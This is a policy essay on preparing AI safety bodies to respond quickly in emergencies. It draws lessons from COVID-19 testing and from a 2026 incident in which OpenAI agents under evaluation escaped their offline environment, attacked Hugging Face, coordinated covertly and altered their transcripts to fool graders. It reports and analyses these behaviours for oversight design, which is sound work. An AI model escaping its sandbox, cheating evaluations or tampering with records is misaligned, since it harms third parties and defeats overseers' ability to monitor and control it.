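# Designing AI safety institutes and regulators in advance for speed in a crisis

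## What would an AI safety body need to act at crisis speed?

Emergency preparedness for artificial intelligence means arranging in advance how a government would respond if an AI system began to do serious harm. It borrows from pandemic planning, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity, which also prepare for threats whose form and timing are unknown. During COVID-19, some public bodies acted within days while others lost weeks, perhaps partly because of what they had set up beforehand. If so, the public bodies that now oversee AI could copy some of those arrangements.

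Suppose the IT staff of a hospital group notice on a Friday evening that an AI agent, a program that uses other software to carry out tasks on its own, has been changing medication records without instruction. The group rents the agent from a developer, a company that trains and operates advanced AI models, and several thousand other customers use the same model. Who can confirm that the model is the cause? Who can order it stopped, and how soon after the order would it stop?

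The hospital's call might go to a safety institute or a regulator. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks, usually without power to give orders. A regulator has legal power to demand information, give orders and impose penalties. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models and advises the government on what the models could do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand information from these developers, fine them and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

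So the British and American testers could ring the developer and ask it to act, while the Commission could eventually compel it. Despite the organisation chart, it is not certain who would take the call in Washington. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A month later the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the centre had no permanent leader and, citing two unnamed former officials, that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

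### Four stages of response time

Response time runs from the start of a dangerous event to an effective measure against it. It is a sum:

response time = detecting + verifying + deciding + carrying out

**Detecting** lasts until somebody in a position to act learns of the event. People inside the company often know first. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, pointed out that US reporting rules of the time covered the results of formal safety tests, but not a worrying capability that an engineer came across between tests. President Trump revoked the executive order behind those rules in January 2025. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), federal guidance from NIST (the standards institute that houses CAISSI) and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, includes notifying the government among its ten practices, but all ten are voluntary. The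 developer itself can also be slow to learn what happened. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company's own agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, on July 11–13, but OpenAI did not identify them as the likely attackers until July 20.

**Verifying** means establishing whether the report is true, whether the model caused the damage and how far the damage reaches. In the hospital case, a stolen password or a faulty database could produce the same altered records. Even if the agent did alter them, an outsider may have steered it, for example by hiding instructions in text it reads. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude such steered actions from their definition of a "control incident". The distinction matters because blocking one attacker is a much smaller step than shutting a model down for everyone. Whoever checks the report needs the developer's logs, access to the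 model and people who can interpret both. Rushing the check risks a false alarm, meaning an emergency measure against a danger that was absent or too small to justify it.

**Deciding** ends when a person with authority picks a measure. Emergency laws and plans usually require a trigger first, meaning a finding of fact that permits the measure. Such a trigger hardly exists yet for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Wasil and colleagues describe a more mundane delay, in which a junior official receives an alarming report and doesn't know whom to tell, or tells a superior who lacks the background to see why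 it matters.

The **carrying out** stage ends only when the measure works. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off its customers' access. But an open-weight model's parameters are published, so anyone can run a copy. Nobody can recall all the copies, so this stage may never end.

Wasil and colleagues instead divide the time into detection, escalation and response, where "escalation" covers both recognising a threat and reporting it upwards. The four-way split is more useful for design because verifying and deciding fail for different reasons. A body that lacks evidence needs access and testers, but more testers won't help if it has the evidence and no one will authorise action.

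### Which preparation shortens which stage

An access agreement, made before any crisis, lets a public body test a developer's models and see specified records. It speeds up detection, because officials may spot trouble without waiting to be told, and verification, because they don't have to negotiate access to logs during the crisis. Both stages also need technical staff who can interpret the records. Surge staff are qualified people outside the body's daily workforce who have agreed to join it in an emergency.

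Officials can decide faster in a crisis if they have rehearsed the procedures. If they have already settled who chairs the call, what evidence is sufficient, and who signs when the director is unreachable, they can spend their time assessing the model.

Legal authority affects how quickly a safety body can decide to act and carry out its decision. A halt order is a binding government order to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system. A standing authority is a legal power, enacted before the crisis, that officials can use without new legislation. If officials have standing authority to issue halt orders, lawyers don't have to search old statutes for a legal basis, and a developer that disputes an order has a reason to comply before contesting it. But if the law requires proof of imminent mass harm before officials can use that authority, verification takes longer, and the whole response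 may be no faster.

An AI safety body needs money at all four stages. Its funding has to cover monitoring, on-call testers, the computing power to reproduce a failure, and the exercises. Much of it goes to standby capacity, meaning staff, equipment, contracts or funds that the body keeps ready for an emergency and leaves partly idle until then.

How much any of these measures helps depends on which stages of the response take the most time. Suppose the hospital's agent starts altering records at ten on Friday morning and staff notice at six in the evening. The safety institute has no access to the logs and its testers are at home, so verifying the problem takes until Monday morning. Deciding what to do takes another day, and the shutdown takes four hours. The figures below are invented, and each of the three improvements makes one stage four times as fast.

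| Stage (hours) | No preparation | Faster shutdown | Faster decision | Faster verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Verifying | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Deciding | 24 | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| Carrying out | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **96** | **93** | **78** | **51** |

Making the shutdown mechanism four times as fast saves three of the ninety-six hours, while making verification four times as fast ends the crisis at Sunday lunchtime instead of Tuesday morning. In general, if a stage takes a share *s* of the total time and a reform makes it *k* times as fast, the total time falls by a fraction *s*(1 − 1/*k*), so even an instantaneous shutdown could save only about 4 per cent here.

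This arithmetic slightly overstates the value of access and staff, because it assumes that the developer does as asked. If one developer in five refuses, and the government then needs thirty days to find or pass a law, the average response time rises from 96 hours to about 239. A standing authority that makes the refusing developer comply in two days cuts the average to about 105 hours. Legal authority matters mainly when a developer refuses and makes no difference in the four cases out of five where the developer cooperates, so a record of cooperation is a poor guide to its value.

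Some failures will happen too fast for any of the responses in the table. Participants in a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, as MeriTalk reported in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The first barrier against such failures has to be automatic and run by the developer. NIST, NSA and CISA accordingly recommend that developers write down their intended responses to defined scenarios, enforce those responses automatically and build ways to cut an agent off quickly. A public body would then have the slower job of determining whether the cut-off worked, whether other customers are exposed and when the model may run again.

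### Who has argued for preparing in advance

Most writing on loss of control is about preventing it. Gruetzemacher (2026) criticizes this focus in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* and proposes a scheme for managing incidents. The scheme first separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. A smaller literature on government readiness began in 2024.

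In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues published early recommendations for the US federal government. They asked for regular interviews with employees of AI companies, a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. A new preparedness unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the president's security advisers, and agencies would write plans with triggers and test them in drills. They also set out the first 48 hours of a response to a model that is rapidly speeding up AI research: halt its development, secure its weights (the learned parameters that make up the model) and convene experts. However, none of their ten headline recommendations would create a legal power to order that halt. The proposals are strongest on detecting emergencies and passing warnings upwards. They rest on invented scenarios,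 which can reveal gaps such as a missing phone number but can't show how often those gaps would matter.

A year later RAND, an American research organisation, published work by Somani and colleagues, who want governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They say developers should write escalation protocols, rehearse them and prepare quick, flexible containment measures, while governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who come forward. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. In that case, the eight hours of detection in the table above, which none of the three improvements shortened, could matter more than all the rest, because the harm done per hour may not be constant.

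*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), written by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for an administration wary of regulation, calls for a government that can spot emerging risks, change policy quickly, and respond to incidents. It recommends giving CAISI more money and making it the lead agency on AI risks. Officials would draft contingency plans, hold regular tabletop exercises with companies, and work out how to make information-sharing and testing compulsory if voluntary arrangements fail. To persuade people who dislike regulation, CNAS argues that a government with a practised response is less likely to panic after an accident and impose sweeping restrictions, as happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. That seems plausible, though it depends on the practised response going well. The call to strengthen CAISI seemed to have had little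 success a year later, when the Associated Press reported that the centre had lost staff and stopped publishing its research.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, makes the most far-reaching proposal. Safety institutes would have formal mandates for crisis response and enough funding to carry them out. Governments would prepare contingency powers, including powers to obtain data rapidly and temporarily restrict operations, that take effect when pre-defined triggers are met. Developers would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, and allied institutes would form joint rapid-response teams.

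Wilkinson and colleagues draw on interviews and three past crises: the financial crisis of 2007–08, COVID-19, and WannaCry, a 2017 computer attack that locked files for ransom and disrupted British hospitals. They treat the response to COVID-19 as an example of the improvisation to avoid. They say the young National Cyber Security Centre could coordinate the British response to WannaCry because of its technical credibility. Their account supports the case for skilled people more than the case for emergency powers. An independent researcher stopped the spread the same evening by buying a domain name, without a government order, and a software patch had been available since March, though many organisations had not installed it.

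The idea also has support in China. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined other experts in September 2024 to urge governments to create institutions for AI emergency preparedness, and a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services a year later.

Critics object that standby capacity costs money every year for an emergency whose frequency nobody can yet estimate. They also fear that officials who can shut a model down within hours could use that power to punish a company or silence a service. Wilkinson and colleagues would limit this danger with judicial limits and public scrutiny. Lawmakers can also add a sunset clause, which ends a power or an order on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

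## Was it preparation that made some COVID-19 responses fast?

South Korea and the United States each confirmed a first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020, and each authorised a first test kit on 4 February. Six weeks later South Korea had run more than 290,000 tests and the United States about 60,000, according to Dawn's *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), a Reuters investigation. South Korea had run about thirty times as many tests per person.

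South Korea and the United States had both prepared, and the United States had the older emergency law, but part of the US preparation slowed its response. The usual explanation, that South Korea had prepared and the United States hadn't, is therefore half right.

Testing belongs to the verifying stage of a response, because officials can't isolate infected people until a laboratory has identified them. Both governments needed private companies and hospital laboratories to help with the testing, much as a safety institute needs AI developers and outside testers.

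### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by another coronavirus, to South Korea, and 186 people caught it. At first the national disease control agency did all the testing. Regional public laboratories joined on 30 May and forty hospitals on 6 June. No manufacturer had an approved test kit, so hospitals had to use products sold for research, and officials lost time finding out which were accurate, as agency staff recalled a decade later (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025, *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*).

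The government then added two clauses to its medical device regulations. In a public health emergency, these clauses let the drug regulator exempt a test kit from the normal examination at the disease control agency's request (Kim 2022, *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*). Officials first used the power in August 2016, for Zika and MERS kits. The agency also set up a standing forum with private experts. Lee (2020), in *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*, puts the budget for infectious diseases and quarantine at $58 million before the change and $135 million in 2016, about half of it for research and development.

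On 17 December 2019 the agency held a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. In the scenario, a family returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia and infected colleagues and medical staff, according to RNZ's *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (2020), another Reuters report. The exercise showed that the laboratory lacked a test that could detect all coronaviruses, including new ones. *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency* (Kim, Kang and colleagues) describes how staff prepared one in the first days of January. On 19 January it gave a positive result for a traveller from Wuhan at Incheon airport, and genetic sequencing confirmed the new virus.

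The exercise probably saved days rather than weeks. The World Health Organization (WHO) put a specific test for the virus on its website on 13 January, before South Korea had found an infected patient, so even without the exercise the agency could presumably have had that test working by about the time it needed it. The gain was clearer in the regions, where all eighteen regional public laboratories were running the general coronavirus test by 24 January and had the specific one by the end of the month, a head start of about a week. Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the drill, told Reuters that it had saved much time but that the match with reality was "blind luck". The agency's laboratory task force had sorted unknown diseases into five groups, from respiratory to haemorrhagic, and could have chosen a different group for the drill.

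On 27 January, when South Korea had four known cases, officials called representatives of more than twenty companies away from their lunar New Year holiday to a meeting in Seoul's main railway station. The officials asked them to develop a test and promised swift approval. Two days later the agency published its own test method for companies to work from. Agency staff and the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine compared the companies' kits with that method, and the drug regulator authorised the first one on 4 February.

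Three days after that, 47 medical institutions began testing, after their staff had trained and passed a proficiency check. Park and colleagues report that national capacity was then 20,000 tests a day, but Kim and colleagues date that figure to 9 March, by which time 118 institutions could test. The later date seems more plausible. The first 47 institutions had been testing for eleven days when a large outbreak surfaced at a church in the city of Daegu on 18 February.

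South Korea took a risk to move quickly, leaving part of the verification until after it had authorised test kits. The regulator authorised the kits without clinical validation, as *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction* notes. Officials later checked that laboratories got the same results as the government on early patient samples.

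### The American delay

The American plan relied on one supplier, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which would develop the test and send kits to state and local public laboratories once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised them. The FDA authorised them on 4 February. By 8 February some laboratories were complaining that a component gave inconclusive results, and the CDC did not send out new kits until late in the month. Fortune (2020) reported that only 12 laboratories in the country could test until the last week of February, and 31 public health laboratories could by the 29th.

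A bad first batch is an ordinary accident, and Europe had one too. Contaminated commercial test ingredients delayed testing in several countries. But according to *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination*, 38 European laboratories in 24 countries could already test by 29 January, so a failure in one place didn't stop testing elsewhere.

American hospitals and universities had laboratories that could have filled the gap, but the emergency declaration stopped them by requiring the FDA to authorise their tests first. In normal times a laboratory could develop a test for its own patients with less scrutiny. Many laboratories had never applied for an authorisation, and *Proceedings of the Clinical Microbiology Open 2022* lists that inexperience among the causes of delay. On 24 February the association of public health laboratories wrote to the FDA commissioner,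 Stephen Hahn, asking him to let its members use their own tests. He replied two days later that false results could harm patients and mislead policy. On 29 February, 22 days after South Korean hospitals had started testing, the FDA allowed laboratories to start before it had finished its review, provided they filed an application within fifteen business days.

Auditors at the US health department later investigated both the CDC and the FDA. HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) found that the laboratory in charge had no written procedures and few resources for developing a kit. BuzzFeed News described that laboratory as small, underfunded and overburdened. The CDC's framework for scaling up a response was still a draft, though staff followed it. They had also shipped kits before doing quality control, according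 to *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States*, and the FDA's authorisation had waived its usual manufacturing standards. So the US had also relaxed quality checks for the one product that everyone depended on.

The FDA was slow to notice how little testing was being done. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) attributes this partly to the agency's limited contact with the laboratories using the kit. The audit also partly supports Hahn's caution, because some problematic tests reached the market once the FDA loosened its rules.

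### Which preparations made the difference?

The steps in the two countries correspond, loosely, to the five measures that an AI safety body might prepare.

| Measure | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Emergency law for test kits; first approval 4 February | Authorisation rule blocked other laboratories until 29 February |
| Access agreements | Standing forum with experts; meeting with test makers 27 January | Limited FDA contact with laboratories |
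| Reserve technical staff | Hospital laboratories trained and checked by 7 February | Capable laboratories waiting for permission |
| Emergency money | Larger infectious disease budget from 2016 | Few resources for the laboratory making the kit |
| Rehearsed procedures | Zika approvals in 2016; exercise in December 2019 | No written procedures for developing a kit, and a faulty first batch |

Kim found that only the United States and South Korea had emergency authorisation laws before the pandemic. Having such a law therefore can't explain the gap between them, but the laws' different purposes might. Congress passed the American law in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, mainly to get drugs to people exposed in an attack. South Korea wrote its law to find infected people. Because both laws grant permission rather than impose bans, they support a standing power to halt AI systems only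 by analogy. Governments can also legislate fast when they are frightened enough, as Britain did with its Coronavirus Act in March 2020.

A rule like the American one could also delay testing in an AI crisis. If an emergency declaration allowed only approved bodies to test a suspect model, university and company researchers might spend the first week applying for approval.

There is little evidence on the role of money. South Korea's extra spending came from an ordinary budget years before the pandemic, so it provides no evidence about whether a fund that officials can release during a crisis would have helped.

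The Korean account comes from agency staff, who have an interest in how it is told. Park and colleagues report that after the WHO declared Zika an international emergency in 2016, the agency took about 60 days to get test kits authorised and recruit private laboratories, against 10 days for COVID-19. They credit the Zika experience for the difference, since both tests used the same laboratory technique and officials could reuse the procedures. But there was little urgency over Zika, which infected 14 people in South Korea between March and October 2016, so the comparison may overstate how much that experience helped.

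MERS is arguably the fairer comparison, and by one measure the five years of preparation that followed it saved no time. Hospitals began testing for MERS 18 days after the first reported case, if we date that case to 19 May 2015. In 2020 they began testing for COVID-19 18 days after the first confirmed case.

I don't think that is the right conclusion, though.

The virus was new in 2020, while scientists had known the MERS virus since 2012. Regional laboratories joined in after four days instead of eleven, and hospitals had test kits that had been checked. Most importantly, officials brought the hospitals in when they knew of four cases, before the large outbreak rather than during it. Preparation seems to have produced an earlier decision and better tests more than a shorter interval.

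Taiwan's preparation, a simple example of the rehearsed-procedure measure, was mostly about who would be in charge. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, it set up a national health command centre with a central command for epidemics. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) reports that the government activated the epidemic command on 20 January 2020 and had produced at least 124 measures about five weeks later. The command announced the island's first case on 21 January, according to *A COVID-19 Lockdown Tabletop Exercise in New Taipei City, Taiwan*, so Taiwan didn't have to decide who was in charge after the virus arrived.

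### Do better-prepared countries do better?

South Korea's and Taiwan's COVID-19 responses are well known because they went well, so on their own they are poor evidence that preparation made responses fast. Many countries may have prepared and still done badly without getting much attention.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), published in the Lancet, examined which national characteristics were associated with lower infection and fatality rates in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It used modelled estimates of infections and deaths because official counts missed many cases, and it adjusted infection rates for seasonal effects and fatality rates for age and other factors. Scores on preparedness indices had no meaningful association with either rate. These indices included the Global Health Security Index, which had ranked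 the United States first in 2019.

Trust predicted infection rates better than preparedness did. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, the group calculated, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections worldwide. For trust in government, the figure was about 13 per cent. But the relationship may well not be causal, since trusting societies differ from others in many ways, and most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

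Ledesma and co-authors (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, came to a different answer. Well-prepared countries tend to have older populations, which die of COVID-19 at higher rates, and better records, which make their losses look worse. So they counted excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number, and divided them by the deaths one would expect given the country's age structure:

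comparative mortality ratio = observed excess deaths ÷ expected deaths

The expected figure comes from applying a reference country's death rates at each age to each country's population. In an invented example, an old country has 1,200 excess deaths per million where 1,000 would be expected, and a young country has 600 where 300 would be expected. The old country's excess death rate is twice as high, but its ratio of actual to expected excess deaths is 1.2, compared with 2.0 for the young country. After an adjustment for income, countries with higher index scores had lower ratios.

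The result disappeared when Ledesma and co-authors switched to excess-death estimates from the WHO and the Economist, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Some of these researchers had also helped build the index. The Lancet group had already partly adjusted for age and under-reporting, so the disagreement is partly about which outcome to measure.

Neither study measured how quickly countries responded. They measured infections over 21 months or deaths over the whole emergency, which also depend on vaccines, later waves and how long people put up with restrictions. A country could open its laboratories in a week and lose the advantage months later. The indices are just as broad, and a country can score highly despite a faulty test kit and a rule that blocks the alternatives. To test the effect on speed, researchers would need to know when officials in each country first learned of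 the virus, when a working test was available outside the central laboratory, and when someone took the first binding decision. Then they could check whether specific preparations shortened specific intervals between those dates. The two studies are a reason to doubt that general readiness scores predict much, but they leave open whether a particular law or agreement saves a week.

### Slack, delegation and adaptable plans

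Public administration offers several accounts of why preparation might speed things up, and they make different predictions.

Organisational slack is the stock of resources that an organisation doesn't need for its daily work. Cyert and March (1963), in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, argued that slack helps organisations absorb shocks. If so, a lean organisation should stall when demand suddenly jumps, as the CDC's overstretched laboratory did. But the United States as a whole had plenty of slack, with more than a hundred public health laboratories as well as those in hospitals and universities. The rules kept most of them out, which shows that spare capacity helps only if somebody is allowed to use it. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments, by contrast, could draw on research staff already working in hospitals.

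If delegation is what matters, delays should build up where people who could act must first ask permission, especially from someone far from the problem. This fits the American laboratories well. They knew by 8 February that the kit was failing, but the FDA had to approve any alternative and was slow to grasp how little testing was happening. South Korea fits less well, because national officials there made the important decisions themselves and delegated the testing.

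Ansell, Sørensen and Torfing (2021) argue in *The COVID-19 pandemic as a game changer for public administration and leadership?* that some problems change too unpredictably for any plan made beforehand to fit. They recommend "robust governance", meaning arrangements that people can scale up, take apart and recombine, with local discretion within common goals. If they are right, organisations that revise their plans during a crisis should do better than those that stick to the original ones.

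The Korean laboratory revised its protocol for the first suspected patient, which initially covered 34 possible pathogens. Staff cut the list to 13 on 10 January and then to nine as the cause became clearer. In the United States, the infectious disease specialist William Schaffner told Reuters that the CDC and FDA had kept to their usual procedures for too long.

The problem with the theory is that it is easy to call an arrangement robust once it has worked. The FDA also adapted repeatedly, but test developers told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the changes frustrated and confused them. The Koreans had a written protocol to shorten and an approval procedure to reuse, so they did not improvise from nothing either. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier crises that responses work best when they can draw on existing institutions and expertise.

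This is a reason for an AI safety body to prepare the parts of a response that would be useful in many emergencies. Staff could practise getting logs from a developer, qualifying outside testers and checking a result a second time, none of which is tied to one scenario. If the emergency is of a completely new kind, though, even those parts may not help much, as Park and colleagues concede about their ten days.

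### What else could explain the speed

South Korea and Taiwan prepared because they had recently been through an epidemic, and that experience could also have made them fast in other ways. Lee Sang-won told Reuters that the Korean officials' motto was "never again". Officials with that attitude might have called the test makers together at four cases even without an emergency law. The public had changed too. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* cites a 2020 poll in which people followed health advice more closely than they had during MERS. Other governments can copy the law but not the experience of an epidemic. Exercises are supposed to substitute for that experience, yet Britain and the United States had both rehearsed for pandemic influenza.

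State capacity and industry matter as well. South Korea had companies that could make test kits within days, and Park and colleagues say that relying on imports would have taken substantially longer. The country had this capacity partly because of public investment after MERS and partly because it was building a biotech industry anyway. Capacity alone can't explain South Korea's speed, because the United States had at least as much of it.

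Public trust explains the course of the epidemic better than it explains the speed of the early response. People who trust officials are more likely to isolate after a positive test, but it is harder to see how trust would lead a regulator to approve a test kit in a week.

Comparing tests with vaccines in the same country keeps most of these factors constant. South Korea's emergency law covered medical devices such as test kits, but not vaccines. Kim notes that the country was quick to authorise tests and slow to authorise new vaccines, while the United States, whose law was designed for getting medicines to people, was slow with tests and quick with vaccines. The scope of the law might explain why South Korea was fast at one and slow at the other, but memories of MERS, public trust and the quality of the civil service can't. The United States also had stronger reasons to hurry with vaccines,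 which might explain some of the contrast, because it had paid heavily to develop them and had far more deaths to prevent. Still, the pattern fits the other evidence on testing, in which each country was fast at roughly what it had prepared to do. Even South Korea's preparations had gaps. According to *COVID-19 in South Korea*, many of the country's experts thought the preparations after MERS were insufficient, and the specialised infectious disease hospitals had not been built.

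## How does an AI emergency differ from a pandemic?

South Korean hospitals began testing for COVID-19 eighteen days after the country's first confirmed case, which was fast by the standards of 2020. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face and went from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in under thirteen hours. Hugging Face locked them out on the third day. A response at South Korea's pace would have begun about two weeks after the attack ended.

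In an AI emergency, unlike in a pandemic, a single company may hold most of the evidence and may be able to switch the hazard off. The AI system may tamper with the records that investigators need, and both the company and the controls for shutting the system down may be in another country.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to have no internet access. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any model. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, where they expected to find material about the test. An internal research model that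 OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, did the rest.

A second account comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

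Most of the dates below come from two reports. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline for the last action on 13 July, and *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) gives the date of the conference talk. Times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access |
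| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the agents; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's servers first give the agents confidential data |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last agent action that Hugging Face could reconstruct |
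| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert sounds at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the internal model and its close relatives |
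| 5 August | OpenAI presents its findings at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

### How long each stage took

OpenAI took about twelve days to respond after the first confirmed leak of confidential data. Verifying and deciding are in one row because the report does not show when one ended and the other began.

| Stage | From and to | Length | What might have shortened it |
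|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 11 July, 04:38 to 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours | Access agreement, technical staff |
| Verifying and deciding | 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5½ hours | Rehearsed procedures |
| Carrying out | 19 July, 17:37 to 23 July | About 4 days | Rehearsed procedures |

Detection took roughly 70 per cent of the time. A legal power to halt the model would not have shortened those eight days, because nobody knew until 20 July which developer to send the order to. Emergency money wouldn't have helped OpenAI either, though a smaller victim than Hugging Face might have needed it to pay for the investigation.

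The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face ended it by locking the agents out, though luck helped. METR found that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because some outside process killed them for reasons METR doesn't know.

Hugging Face's own detection time is harder to measure, because its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives no time for the first alert. The attackers spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Afterwards, the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had caused some delay.

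By 19 July agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and in the five and a half hours between the alert and the shutdown they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for the most severe alerts. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which somebody has to show that the danger is real before anything stops. The rule would have required a pause on 27 June if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe, because the alert was true.

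A rule this strict suits an internal test, which a company can restart a few days later. It would be much less suitable for a model that thousands of hospitals use, because a false alarm there could do real damage.

OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, automatic monitoring would have saved more time than any of the five measures. But METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

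### Who has the evidence

In the pandemic, any competent laboratory with a patient's sample could look for the virus. After the attack on Hugging Face, the evidence was split between two companies. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacking agents' actions but didn't know which model had produced them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know the agents had attacked anyone.

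OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, whether its data was safe, but the companies did not make the connection until three days later. By then, OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

After the disclosure, access agreements might have saved the most time at this step. A safety institute with agreements at every large developer could have sent each one the account names used in the attack on 16 July and asked it to search its logs. The search might have taken one day instead of four. It would have failed if the attacker's developer had no agreement, and it could not have started before Hugging Face noticed the attack.

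Outside investigators depended on OpenAI even after that. They began work there on 29 July, nine days after the company identified its agents. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI was forthcoming and that, except where the report notes otherwise, the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of its judgment calls in drafting the report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

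### Tampering with the records

The coronavirus mutated, but unlike the agents, it couldn't read about the tests for it. The agents had read the paper describing their test and concluded that a grader would search their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but the agents still worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run.

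METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small experiments and easy to spot, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting entries afterwards, but it couldn't rule that out. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had held administrator access to the service that stored it.

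METR's analysis had another weak point. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had AI agents read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR says it noticed no lies from the agents but isn't confident that it would have caught any.

A safety body can prepare for some of this. Its access agreements could require developers to copy agents' logs, as they are generated, to a store the agents can't reach. It could also keep a different developer's model ready for the analysis. Deciding whether to keep the emergency triggers secret is harder. If a government publishes exactly which behaviour triggers an emergency, a model can read the list, but if the triggers are secret, developers and courts have little basis for holding officials to account.

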